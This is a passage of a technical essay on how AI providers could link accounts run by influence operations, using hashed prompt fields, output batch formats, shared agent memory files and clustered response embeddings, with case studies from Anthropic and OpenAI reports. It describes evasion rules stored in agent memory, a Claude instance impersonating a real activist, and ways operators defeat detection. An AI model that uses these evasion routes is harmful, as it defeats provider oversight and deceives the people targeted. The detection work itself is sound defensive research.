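The program hashes the `home` branch of this tree first, then uses the result as one of the seven entries from which it computes the hash of the whole file. Maureen's and Luca's files get the same hash, which a provider could look up in the same kind of table it keeps for masked prompts.

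Hashing each branch separately helps when an operator puts a persona inside a larger file, perhaps with the post the persona should answer. The larger file has a new hash, but the persona's branch keeps its old one. As with any oversized block, the program should ignore a branch that very many accounts share, such as a town and country under `home`.

Real files are less consistent than these. One persona may have a field for a spouse that another lacks, and a carelessly written script may store an age as text in one file and as a number in the next. Either difference changes the hash. The program can reduce the problem by building a single tree from all of an account's files and marking some fields as optional.

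### Near matches and common fields

Suppose the operator later revises the format, dropping `tone` and adding `client` and `sleep_hours`. The hash of the whole file no longer matches, so the program has to compare the fields. It writes each one with its path and type, for example `home.town: text`, and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. The original has eight fields and the revision has nine. They share seven, so *J* = 7/(8 + 9 − 7) = 0.70. With millions of files, MinHash can find the candidate pairs, as it does for shingles.

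A game studio's character files might contain `name`, `age`, `home.town`, `home.country` and `tone`, plus `weapon`, `catchphrase` and `health`. They share the first five fields with the original, so *J* = 5/(8 + 8 − 5) = 0.45. That is uncomfortably high for a company with no connection to the operation, but almost anybody would use those five fields to describe a character.

The remedy is to give rare fields more weight. One simple rule adds 1 to a field's weight for each factor of ten in its rarity, so a field that one account in ten uses gets a weight of 1, and a field that one in a thousand uses gets a weight of 3. Suppose the five fields that the studio shares with the original each have a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 3. The program divides the total weight of the shared fields by the total weight of all the fields in either file.

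| File compared with the original | Fields shared | Plain similarity | Weight shared | Weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's revised version | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 13 of 20 | 0.65 |
| Game studio's character file | 5 of 11 | 0.45 | 5 of 23 | 0.22 |

The revised version's score falls slightly because it adds two rare fields. The studio's score falls by half, which leaves much more room for a threshold between the two scores.

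A provider should also put more trust in field names that appear in the request than in names that appear only in the response. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), an analysis of prompt templates in real applications, divides requests for JSON into three components: the demand for JSON itself, the names of the attributes, and descriptions of what each attribute should contain. If a developer demands JSON without naming the attributes, the model generates the names, so two unrelated developers may get identical field names simply because they use the same model. If the request contains descriptions, the provider can also use shingles to compare their wording.

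An operator can defeat the comparison by renaming the fields. The operator must then update every part of the program that reads `politics`, but a coding model could do that in minutes. The provider can still compare the fields' types and nesting. These prove little for a file as small as Maureen's, because many unrelated files will have a couple of numbers, some text and one nested branch. A file with 60 fields on five levels is much less likely to match another by chance.

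### Fifteen headlines, three stories and fifteen image prompts

An output format can be distinctive without field names. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake-news network used a program called `fake_news_3.py`, which requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The stories, written in Bengali, promoted the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and provided material for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. The program sent its requests through Claude's API, and the output passed through fixed cloud-storage folders as it was turned into audio and video.

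Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, exactly what 100 batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts would produce. Spread over 29 accounts, that is between three and four batches per account, or about 52 headlines and 10 stories. The totals are minimums, and some accounts may have done far more than others. Still, a small publisher could easily request that much in an afternoon, so a limit on volume would probably not have exposed the average account. Twenty-nine accounts that all request the same batch in Bengali are much easier to notice if someone groups them.

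The masking used on the data-analyst prompt would destroy this clue, because it replaces every number with the same marker. To use counts, a provider has to keep the numbers that specify the output ("15 headlines") and mask those in the data ("4,812 hospital admissions"). It can also count the items in the responses, since a numbered list of 15 headlines has 15 entries in any language, however the operator phrased the request. Models sometimes return one item too many or too few, so the program should use the most common count across several responses.

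The program can store the result as a short record for each account, with the number of items of each kind, the typical length, the language and the format, and then use these records for blocking. The 29 accounts form 406 pairs, and if they all shared one record, the program would propose every pair for comparison.

Some output counts are better evidence of a link between accounts than others. The Kenyan operator ordered tweets in batches of exactly 50, a round number that many marketing agencies might also choose. The Bangladeshi pattern is more unusual because it has three parts in a fixed ratio, although equal numbers of headlines and image prompts would be expected if each headline was to have a picture.

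Anthropic expected the operator to return with new accounts and built detections around the operation's behaviour to catch them. The indicators it lists for this case, which it shared with social media platforms and other partners, include the scripts and the "fabricated content output format". Anthropic therefore treats structure as a way to recognise the operation later, though it does not say that the batch sizes drew its attention to the network.

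How long such an indicator lasts depends on the operator, who can change 15 headlines to 12 by editing one number. The 3 in the program's name suggests there were earlier versions.

### Seventy news sites and one account

The network of about 70 fabricated news sites used a more elaborate format. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, the French advertising agency, and says all the prompts specified a fixed JSON structure, formatted HTML (the code that lays out a web page), exact character limits, and three to four internal links per article. The operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The publishing software still required the same format when the language, opinion and wording changed.

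One Claude account produced everything, so Anthropic had no separate accounts to link. If the agency had opened an account for each site, there would have been 70 accounts and 2,415 pairs, and the format would have been an obvious feature to compare. The case shows that a format can stay constant across languages and political positions, but it provides no evidence about how well a provider could use a shared format to link accounts.

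Each element of the format is ordinary. *From Prompts to Templates* found that JSON was the most common output format in the templates it analysed. The most common types of constraint were exclusions (46.0 per cent), inclusions (35.6 per cent) and word counts (10.5 per cent). Length limits have an innocent purpose, since short answers are easier to use and cost less.

A combination of ordinary features can nevertheless be rare. Suppose that 40 per cent of accounts ask for JSON, 10 per cent for HTML, 10 per cent for exact character limits, and 2 per cent for three to four internal links. If these choices were independent, the share of accounts making all four would be

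0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00008

In a million accounts, that is 80. JSON alone would leave 400,000 accounts to consider, and even the links would leave 20,000.

The choices aren't independent, however. Anthropic says the agency designed its articles to raise the sites' search rankings, and many honest businesses pay for articles for the same purpose. Their software needs JSON, their web pages need HTML, their titles have to fit in search results, and their sites benefit from internal links. If 5,000 of the million accounts belong to such businesses and a fifth of those request all four features, then 1,000 honest accounts share the combination, more than twelve times the number we would get by multiplying the percentages.

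A provider should therefore ask how rare a combination is among customers who do similar work. Exact values could help to distinguish these customers. Two web publishers may both limit the length of a title, a summary and an article, but they are less likely to both choose limits of 57, 143 and 3,180 characters. Some limits are conventional, so a provider would learn very little from finding the same 60-character title limit in two accounts.

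Anthropic identified the account through continuing investigations into influence operations in the region. It also reports signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Anthropic mentions the prompt format only when describing how the operation produced articles, and doesn't report it as the means of detection. It later introduced detections based on the operation's behaviour, and these may use the prompt format.

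### OpenAI's "Data Center Bandwagon" cluster

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a set of accounts but reports no format that they shared. OpenAI calls them a cluster because its investigators attribute them to one operation, and the term does not imply that an algorithm grouped them. The accounts used ChatGPT, so people may have typed many of the prompts by hand, which requires a fixed format less than scripting does.

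OpenAI named this operation "Data Center Bandwagon" because it generated comments and images claiming that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese, asked for text in English and Chinese, and used VPNs to hide their location because OpenAI does not allow access from China. They posed as Americans of various backgrounds, including Chinese immigrants working as clerks or studying in the United States. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents, including Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li. OpenAI thinks the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

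Much of this evidence only weakly links the accounts. Many people ask ChatGPT in Chinese for answers in English, and electricity prices are a common subject. The work reports, which the users uploaded or asked ChatGPT to edit, are stronger evidence because they describe the team's aims and methods. If several accounts were used to work on the same report, that would link them more convincingly than a shared subject. OpenAI does not say whether this happened.

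OpenAI also doesn't say how many accounts it banned, what first drew attention to them, or whether they shared payment details, devices, network addresses or prompt wording. It therefore doesn't report using structure to detect these accounts or to find others later. The closest it comes to a structural finding is its description of the repetitive office tasks users gave ChatGPT: extracting usernames, putting X or YouTube links in front of them, removing hyperlinks and arranging data for worksheets. A provider could compare the order of such tasks across accounts, although any marketing department might have a similar routine.

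The report's other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", is more like the Bangladeshi pattern. Its users often asked for comments in specific bulk quantities, with short character limits and a colloquial tone, but OpenAI does not publish the numbers. They also specified that cartoons about US trade policy show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. That instruction is more distinctive than a character limit, and a program that compared only formats would miss it.

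One work report from the data-centre team recommended having backup accounts on Facebook and keeping the accounts' activity separate, so that the platform would not detect the coordination. The team could take the same precautions with its accounts at a model provider to avoid having them linked.

OpenAI connected accounts on X through a post by an unrelated user, which accounts from "Tech and Tariffs" and from a network spreading false claims about a ChatGPT data leak had quoted within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that quoted the post and found that all appeared inauthentic, were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. It was more cautious about shared content. One "Tech and Tariffs" account on X had posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had also used, but OpenAI judged that this was not enough to connect the two operations.

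## An Iranian opposition network joined by shared instruction files

OpenAI would not connect two operations based on a few shared images. Anthropic had far more shared material in a case it calls GTG-84006, where the people involved had no account infrastructure in common and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic linked them to the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). The MEK took part in the 1979 revolution but fell out with the Islamic Republic soon afterwards.

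The users worked through a platform called "Viktor", which ran an AI agent, a program that lets a model carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each workspace (a separate area on the platform) kept its own long-term memory files. Over time the users filled these with banned words, approved sources, rules for managing social media accounts and ways to avoid detection, so the agent could keep producing content without someone directing every session. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the memory as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. Anthropic found that every workspace used the same playbook.

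In the most intrusive part of the operation, a user had Claude impersonate a real activist. The user gave it about 8,400 of the man's Telegram posts to read and told it in Persian that it was now him. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as investigators know were unaware that an AI was involved. The impersonating accounts sent a fake breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The network also collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It analysed 51,944 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of these people.

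Other users produced more familiar propaganda. They made talking avatars that looked like average Iranians to promote the ten-point plan of Maryam Rajavi, the NCRI's president, and ran groups of Instagram accounts whose first posts avoided naming the MEK. An impersonated chat, a psychological profile and an Instagram caption have little wording in common, so shingles or embeddings of the output would have done little to connect this work, and the instructions behind it were a better place to look for links.

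### What Anthropic could not verify

The best evidence of who was responsible comes from the operators' jobs, the outlets they used and what users wrote, rather than from matching files. According to Anthropic, at least four of the people running the campaign work for official NCRI media, and the operation distributed its material through the NCRI's own broadcast and social media outlets. Users referred to a committee that approved content, a review process that went from correctors up to managers, and the MEK's leadership. They also repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract".

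Anthropic concludes from the committee and the references to the leadership that central tasking is likely, but says it cannot verify the degree of central control. It assigns no confidence level to the link with the MEK and NCRI, though it assigns them in other cases. So the evidence fits either one directed operation or a looser arrangement in which staff and supporters shared files and mostly ran their own projects.

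The political content is weaker evidence than the employment records. Most of the output was in Persian, and it replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". An MEK supporter with no connection to the network might write the same things.

The NCRI does not appear to have responded publicly. YJC, an Iranian news site that calls the MEK a terrorist organisation, used the findings against the group and noted that in April 2021 Facebook removed 128 accounts, 41 pages and 21 groups linked to the MEK in Albania. The earlier removal makes the accusation more plausible, but YJC's article contains no independent evidence about the Claude accounts.

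### Containment

Anthropic has not published the memory files or explained how it compared them. "The same playbook" could mean a file that users copied word for word, or a set of habits written down differently in each workspace. If users copied a file, a provider could find the copies. Jaccard similarity would be the wrong measure for this because it drops sharply when one text is much longer than the other.

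Suppose an instruction file has 500 distinct shingles, and somebody's full prompt has 10,000, including all 500 from the file. The Jaccard similarity is 500/10,000, or 0.05. With the 20 bands of five that suited the data-analyst prompt, the program would propose this pair about six times in a million. Containment measures how much of the file the prompt includes:

*C*(file, prompt) = shingles in both / shingles in the file = 500/500 = 1

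The order of comparison matters, because only 5 per cent of the prompt is in the file. Very short texts can also reach a containment of 1 by accident. "Always answer in Persian" has two three-word shingles, and thousands of unrelated prompts could include both, so the program should ignore any text below a minimum length.

One might hope to get containment cheaply from the MinHash signatures that the provider already stores. If a file has *a* shingles, a prompt has *b*, and they share *s*, then *J* = *s*/(*a* + *b* − *s*), which rearranges to

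*s* = *J*(*a* + *b*)/(1 + *J*)

With the exact *J* of 0.05, this gives 0.05 × 10,500/1.05 = 500, the correct number of shared shingles. But a signature of 100 numbers only estimates *J*, here with a standard error of about 0.022. An estimate one standard error too low gives about 290 shared shingles, and one standard error too high gives about 700, more than the file contains. The provider would need much longer signatures or a different index.

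A bigger difficulty is that containment requires a file to search for, which an investigator has only after finding one in a banned account. Before that, the provider just has two long prompts that each contain the file somewhere. If the rest of their text differs, the containment of either prompt in the other is 0.05. As with Alibaba's fixed prompt, the program has to compare smaller pieces of the prompts, small enough for the file to fill several of them.

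### Finding a file inside many prompts

The program first removes the platform's text. An agent's own instructions can be far longer than anything its customers write, and leaving them in makes every customer look related. Suppose three workspaces each send 10,000 shingles, 9,000 of them from the platform. In workspaces A and B, the remaining 1,000 are a 500-shingle file that both hold and 500 shingles of each workspace's own notes. Workspace C is unrelated to them, and its remaining 1,000 shingles are its own.

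| Pair | Jaccard similarity with platform text | Jaccard similarity without it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, which share a file | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| A and C, which are unrelated | 0.82 | 0 |

A provider can recognise the platform's text by looking for passages that occur in nearly all the workspaces on that platform, or by asking the vendor for a copy. The first method fails if most of the workspaces the provider can see belong to the operation. The operation's file would then look like platform text, and the program would delete the evidence.

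Next, the program splits the remaining text into passages. Anthropic's investigators saw doctrine stored in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and list items, and these are good places to cut. In continuous prose, the program can hash each run of five words and cut wherever the hash is divisible by 50. The passages then average about 50 words, and an inserted word affects only the passage around it and perhaps the next one. If the program cut after every 50 words instead, one extra word near the top would move every later cut, and none of the later passages would match. Lists of banned words need to be sorted first, since two users may keep the same words in a different order.

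The program then hashes each passage and adds it to an index of accounts, like the table for masked prompts. It ignores passages that many accounts use and ranks pairs of accounts by how many rare passages they share. One shared passage might be a quotation, but a dozen from the same file would be hard to explain that way.

An index like this can also piece together a file that the provider never receives whole. An agent may load only the part of its memory that a task requires, so the banned words might arrive on Monday and the approved sources on Thursday. The index records both under the same account. A provider that compared single requests would have too little text to compare.

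The last step is to follow the file as it changes. If each revision keeps 90 per cent of the passages in the one before, the tenth revision keeps about 35 per cent of the original (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A program that compares every file only with the first version may therefore fail to match later ones. Comparing each version with its recent predecessors would avoid this, but a series of close matches could eventually link the file to somebody else's.

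The mistakes in a shared file and the dates of its edits can help show how its users are connected. Scholars work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which by looking for repeated mistakes, and a misspelt channel name that appears in two workspaces is the same kind of evidence. If a user in one workspace adds a rule in March, the rule appears in three others within a day, and the same thing happens in April and May, the users are probably still in touch with one another or with someone who distributes updates. People who had each copied the file once would have no reason to make the same changes at the same time.

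Agents complicate this by editing their own memory. Two copies of a file may differ because the model summarised or reworded them without human involvement. Exact hashes would not match the reworded passages, but names and account handles would often remain.

### Is "Viktor" a commercial product?

Anthropic describes "Viktor" as a shared agent platform based on Claude, without naming its maker. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a commercial agent with the same name had launched publicly in February and that more than 2,000 organisations were using it in Slack and Microsoft Teams. The commercial agent has a free tier and a persistent memory, which its developer calls "Skills". On its website, the developer claims more than 13,200 workspaces.

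The timing would fit, because Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The two descriptions are also fairly similar, since both involve workspaces that each have a lasting memory. But the report doesn't identify the platform as this product, and a shared first name is weak evidence, so the company may have had nothing to do with the case.

Viktor's apparent arrangement with model providers counts against the identification. Viktor lets each workspace choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and says that every provider works under a no-training agreement, which suggests that the company buys access to the models itself. If so, Anthropic would receive requests from thousands of businesses through one vendor's account, and would have to separate the workspaces inside it. Anthropic's statement that the actors did not share account infrastructure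 seems to fit people with their own accounts better, though some of them could have used both Viktor and their own accounts.

If the platform was the commercial one, its standard text would be useless for linking users, as with any popular harness, because it would match every pair of its 13,200 workspaces. That is about 87 million pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. Only the operation's own files could support a link, and they would be rather good evidence, because Viktor promises that skills and memory never pass from one customer to another. If that promise holds, two customers with the same evasion rules could not have got them from each other through the platform, so someone must have put the rules into both workspaces.

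If the operation built "Viktor" for itself, the platform's text would also be distinctive, and access to the platform would already suggest that its users were connected. The provider would still want to know whether an outside developer had built it for several clients.

### Other reasons for having the same file

Users may have the same instructions because they learned from the same teacher. Anthropic mentions that an actor in one of its influence cases was building a course to teach this kind of workflow, but does not say which case. If 200 students of such a course each pasted the sample file into their own account, and one operation used the file in six accounts, linking every account with the file would produce 21,115 pairs. Both accounts in every pair would contain the file, but only 15 pairs would join two of the operation's accounts, a precision of 0.07 per cent.

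Public documents cause the same problem. The MEK's founding doctrine could appear in the API account of a historian, a translator or an Iranian official who monitors the group. Lists of banned words also circulate, because many honest marketers want to avoid phrases that make their copy sound machine-written. A user with no connection to the network is much less likely to have a rule that names five particular Instagram accounts and the order in which they should post.

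A playbook sold by subscription is harder to rule out, because the seller may send every customer the same update on the same day, which would look like the synchronised edits of a single operation. A provider could check whether the file also appears in accounts with other politics or other clients, as one would expect if it were on general sale. It could also look for work passing between accounts. If one user's draft appeared in another user's account for correction an hour later, a common supplier would not explain it. The review process in GTG-84006 might have left such traces, but Anthropic does not report any.

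Anthropic has evidence beyond the files, which counts against some of these explanations. A course might explain identical evasion rules in several workspaces, but not four people who work for NCRI media or references to the same leadership. Colleagues could still have received the same instructions through in-house training and then applied them to separate projects. In that case there would still be a link to the NCRI, but perhaps not a single centrally run campaign.

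The distinction would matter most to someone on the edge of the network. Impersonating the activist was reason enough for Anthropic to ban that user, regardless of who else had the playbook. But if a volunteer received the file from a friend and used it to write openly pro-MEK posts, the shared file alone would be a bad reason to treat the two alike.

### One user and hundreds of sessions

A file can also recur because the same person keeps using it. In GTG-84002, a single actor ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. Anthropic found that a master doctrine file instructed the persona in hundreds of sessions to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The actor built a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation for a front group, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The operation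 also included detailed files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists.

Three hundred sessions from one person would form 44,850 matching pairs. Repetition within an account shows that a user has a settled routine, but it is no evidence that separate people are working together. A program that counts matching sessions could mistake one busy user for a network, so it should count each file once per account.

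The doctrine file would help investigators link accounts if the actor returned under another name. A new account with the same long, private file would very probably belong to the same person or a close associate. Investigators would not first have to explain how several strangers had obtained the file, as they did with GTG-84006, where the users were different people.

The "Deadshot" file also helped to show whom the work was for, because it named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients. Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence.

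The mission statement is less useful as a fingerprint now that it is public, because a provider that searches for it will also find journalists and researchers who have pasted Anthropic's report into a model to summarise or translate it. The unpublished parts of the file are safer to match on.

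## Whether outputs reveal a shared system prompt: the 288,000-response experiment

If an operation rewrites its instruction file for each account, a search for shared passages will find little. But the responses may still resemble one another if every version makes the model do the same job in the same way. Comparing responses also helps when an operation scatters its instructions through the conversation, because a program that compares system prompts would miss them.

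Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tested whether output alone can reveal a copied system prompt. They considered a company that suspects a rival of stealing its prompt. The company cannot read the rival's prompt, but it can question the rival's product and study the answers. Such theft is realistic, since earlier researchers had extracted prompts from commercial products with success rates above 80 per cent.

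### Twenty-four system prompts

The experiment used four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus. The questions came from eight benchmarks (public collections of test questions), 250 from each. The benchmarks included school mathematics problems (GSM8K), exam questions on 57 subjects (MMLU), medical exam questions (MedQA), short texts to label as positive or negative (SST-2) and news articles to summarise (CNN/DailyMail).

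For each benchmark, the researchers wrote an original system prompt, a clone and an unrelated prompt. In the medical set, the original describes a clinical reasoning assistant for exam questions and requires key findings, possible diagnoses, reasoning and an answer, in that order. The clone paraphrases this prompt, using the terms "clinical clues", "differentials", "analysis" and "best answer". The unrelated prompt is also medical, but it is for designing a curriculum and requires learning objectives, a case outline and an assessment rubric.

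Each scenario combines one of eight benchmarks, one of four models running the original prompt, and one of four models running the suspected copy, which makes 128 scenarios. Each scenario has 250 questions, each answered three times under each of three prompts, for 2,250 responses per scenario and 288,000 in total. These responses come from only 24 system prompts, so the results are better evidence about these eight sets of prompts than about system prompts in general.

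### Centroids, gaps and votes

A model asked the same question three times will give three slightly different answers. To smooth out these differences, the researchers embedded each answer and averaged the three embeddings into a centroid. The centroids for all the questions together form the prompt's fingerprint.

The next step is to compare the suspect's centroid with the original's. Their similarity alone means little, because any two sensible answers to one exam question have a good deal in common. The researchers therefore subtracted the similarity between the original and the unrelated prompt on the same question:

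gap = cos(original, suspect) − cos(original, unrelated)

When Claude ran all three prompts on MMLU, the clone's average similarity was 0.937. The average gap was 0.091, so the unrelated prompt must have averaged about 0.846, which might have been mistaken for a match if seen on its own.

A single question is weak evidence, so the method asks the suspect 25 questions and declares it a copy if the gap is positive for at least 13. Across all scenarios, the gap was positive for 78.6 per cent of questions. If questions were independent and each had that chance of a positive gap, the method would catch a copy more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

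The scenarios differ a good deal, however, and voting helps only if a copy has a positive gap on more than half of the questions. If the gap were positive on 55 per cent of them, a vote over 25 questions would detect the copy about 69 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, 25 questions would be no better than one.

### How well the method recognised copies

Chen and colleagues measure accuracy mainly by AUC, which here is the chance that a clone scores higher than an unrelated prompt on randomly chosen questions. The table averages their results over the eight benchmarks.

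| Model running the suspected copy | AUC, original on the same model | AUC, original on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.967 | 0.845 |
| GPT | 0.875 | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek | 0.867 | 0.681 |
| Qwen | 0.796 | 0.665 |
| Mean | 0.876 | 0.725 |

A provider would mostly care about the middle column, because it sees only traffic to its own models. But one account may use a provider's small model and another its large one, which the experiment did not test.

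The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in similarity scores depends on which prompt produced the answer. The average was 24.4 per cent, which is large by the usual standards for such measures. The figure was 42.9 per cent on GSM8K, where models can set out their working in many ways, but only 1.7 per cent on MMLU, where many questions have one standard answer. Same-model AUC on MMLU was still 0.893 for Claude and 0.918 for GPT. A likely reason is that the gap removes much of the variation between questions, which the 1.7 per cent figure includes.

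In 11 of the 128 scenarios, the AUC was 0.5 or lower, no better than guessing. Five of these involved CUAD, a benchmark of legal contracts, and failed because a data-loading fault silently supplied reading-comprehension passages instead of contracts. Three involved SST-2, whose answers are often shorter than 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and three involved summaries by pairs of models with mismatched styles. Without CUAD, six of 112 scenarios (5.4 per cent) failed, and the average AUCs rise slightly, to about 0.89 on the same model and 0.74 across models.

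Rewording a stolen prompt did not prevent detection. GPT-4o mini rewrote the prompts at three levels, from swapping synonyms to a complete rewrite. With Claude running both the original and reworded versions, the AUC stayed at or above 0.889 on all six benchmarks tested. Outputs might therefore still reveal a prompt like the paraphrased data-analyst template, which shared no three-word sequence with the printed text. But the researchers also found that a small change of style can defeat detection when outputs are short, and they advise against using the method on anyone who may know about it.

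When Claude ran both prompts on MMLU, a simple comparison of word frequencies scored 0.927, higher than the 0.891 for embeddings. Embeddings did better when the copy ran on another model. A provider that compares accounts on one model might get much of the benefit of embeddings by counting words.

### A copied prompt or a similar job

The test was easier than a provider's task because the prompts were unrelated. A model prompted to act as a curriculum designer may answer an exam question with a lesson plan, which is easy to tell from a diagnosis. The difficult comparison would be with an exam tutor prompt written independently by another company, but none of the eight sets contains one.

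Chen and colleagues define two prompts as functionally equivalent if they elicit comparable behaviour, so an honest competitor's tutor could well count as a match. The method also recognises prompts after every sentence has been rewritten, which means it is responding to what a prompt does. Unrelated developers can write prompts that do the same thing. A match is therefore better evidence that two prompts do a similar job than that they share an author.

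The vote has a related weakness when an innocent product's prompt differs from the original about as much as the unrelated prompt does. On any question, the innocent product is then as likely as the unrelated prompt to give the closer answer, so the gap is positive and the vote wrongly declares a copy about half the time. Chen and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for the vote.

If the questions were independent, raising the threshold to 18 out of 25 would cut false alarms to about 2 per cent and still catch about 85 per cent of copies. But they are not independent, and an exam-tutor prompt that was not copied might beat a curriculum-designer prompt on nearly all 25. Several unrelated prompts would make a safer baseline, particularly if some did the same job as the original.

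### Different questions from every account

The researchers describe their method as a tool for verification, not discovery. The owner already has a suspect and sends it the same questions as the original. A provider has no suspect, and its customers choose their own questions. If one account's questions are about bus fares and another's are about parking, the provider has no common question whose effect it can subtract.

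The question usually affects the answer more than anything else. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) report in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to different questions had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same question had a median of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Two unrelated accounts asking the same question could therefore receive much more similar answers than two accounts from one operation asking different questions. A shared template would presumably raise the similarity between the operation's answers above 0.11, but these measurements don't show by how much.

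Unrelated accounts may receive outputs that share the same idea. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected metaphors about time from 25 models and described two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that there were only two clusters, but when they repeated the experiment with 15 models, 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers mentioned a river. A provider that found two accounts comparing time to a river would therefore learn nothing about who runs them.

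Each model also has response patterns that persist when the system prompt changes. In *Forty Questions* (2026), researchers asked 14 models 31 questions that call for one-word answers, four times each, and tried to identify each model from a list of 94. They succeeded 91 per cent of the time even after telling the models to be "Ava, a friendly assistant". These patterns appear in the outputs of all of a model's customers, so they make unrelated accounts look more similar.

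A provider could still run the controlled test on a few suspicious pairs. If it has stored both system prompts, it can run each one on the same 25 questions, three times per question, for 150 responses in total. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to compare responses sampled under two conditions and calculate how surprising the difference would be if the conditions had no effect. Such a test can show that two prompts produce different responses, but finding no difference does not prove that the prompts have a common source, and with enough samples even two versions of one template would show a difference. Customers' contracts also may not allow the provider to run their private prompts for its own investigation.

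### Clustering ordinary traffic

Without common questions, a provider can only look for patterns in the responses it has already generated. It first embeds each response, or a summary of it. It then finds each response's nearest neighbours, leaving out those from the same account, since an account naturally resembles itself. (Doing this for every response is expensive.)

The next step is to group neighbours into clusters. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) shows how to do this for a different kind of text, instructions that people plant in material for AI systems to read. Its researchers found that matching wording was insufficient, because instructions with the same purpose could be worded very differently. They embedded the instructions with a small public model and clustered them with DBSCAN, a method that doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance.

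DBSCAN starts from a text that has enough close neighbours, adds those neighbours to its cluster, then adds theirs, until it finds no more. The researchers counted two texts as neighbours if their cosine distance, which is 1 minus their similarity, was at most 0.4, meaning a similarity of at least 0.6. A text with no dense group nearby stays outside every cluster. Because clusters grow from neighbour to neighbour, two texts at opposite ends of one may have little in common. The researchers labelled each cluster by hand.

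Finally, the provider compares accounts by how much of their output falls into the same clusters. Suppose it has 10,000 accounts. Two of them, the freelancer's and the software firm's, sent the prompts for Dana and Colin, and another belongs to a bakery. The table gives the share of each account's responses in three clusters.

| Cluster | Accounts that use it | Freelancer | Software firm | Bakery |
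|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business emails | 5,000 | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Product descriptions | 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Posts by fed-up residents | 5 | 30% | 30% | 0% |

We can measure the overlap between two accounts by adding the smaller share in each row. The freelancer overlaps with the bakery by 60 + 10 + 0 = 70 per cent and with the software firm by 10 + 10 + 30 = 50 per cent. On this measure the bakery is the freelancer's closest match, because half of all customers write business emails.

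If we count only clusters used by fewer than one in 1,000 accounts, the first two rows drop out. The freelancer and the software firm then overlap by 30 per cent, and neither overlaps with the bakery. An operation could lower the 30 per cent overlap by adding ordinary work to its accounts, but bringing it to zero while still producing the posts would be harder.

The five accounts in the rare cluster are a shortlist for an analyst. Two belong to the operation, but the other three might belong to a residents' association, a novelist and a council training staff to answer complaints.

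### Separating subject from template

The overlap in the table's rare cluster depends on the program grouping posts about bus fares with posts about parking charges. But an embedding of a short post mostly reflects its subject, so the program could easily put Dana's posts with everyone else's complaints about buses and Colin's with everyone else's complaints about parking. The overlap would then disappear.

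The provider could remedy this by adapting the controlled gap. For each subject, it would average the embeddings of other customers' responses and subtract the result from the account's own average. For buses, the difference shows how this account's responses compare with other customers' responses on the same subject. The example below uses invented numbers and includes the real nurse who wanted help with an angry message about fares.

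| Account | Its own average | Other customers on that subject | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, on bus fares | (7, 4) | (6, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Colin, on parking | (2, 9) | (1, 7) | (1, 2) |
| Real nurse, on bus fares | (7, 1) | (6, 2) | (1, −1) |

Before the subtraction, Dana's similarity is 0.93 with the real nurse and 0.67 with Colin, so the program would wrongly link Dana with the nurse. Afterwards, it is 1 with Colin and −0.32 with the nurse.

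In real data, a template is unlikely to shift the outputs on every subject in exactly the same direction, and an unusual subject may have no other customers to average. If the operation accounts for most of the posts on a subject, subtracting the average would also remove much of the pattern the provider is looking for. Still, controlling for subject does seem to remove much of the accidental resemblance between customers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which deals with queries, found that ordinary accounts were barely more coordinated than chance after controlling for subject.

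The other remedy is to have a language model describe each conversation before embedding it, and to ask the model about something other than the conversation's subject. A description such as "short complaints in the voice of an invented local, with a deliberate misspelling" would fit both Dana and Colin. The quality of the clusters then depends on what the model is asked, as Anthropic found with Clio, the conversation-analysis tool it credited in the case of the hundred political personas.

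### What Clio found in 2024

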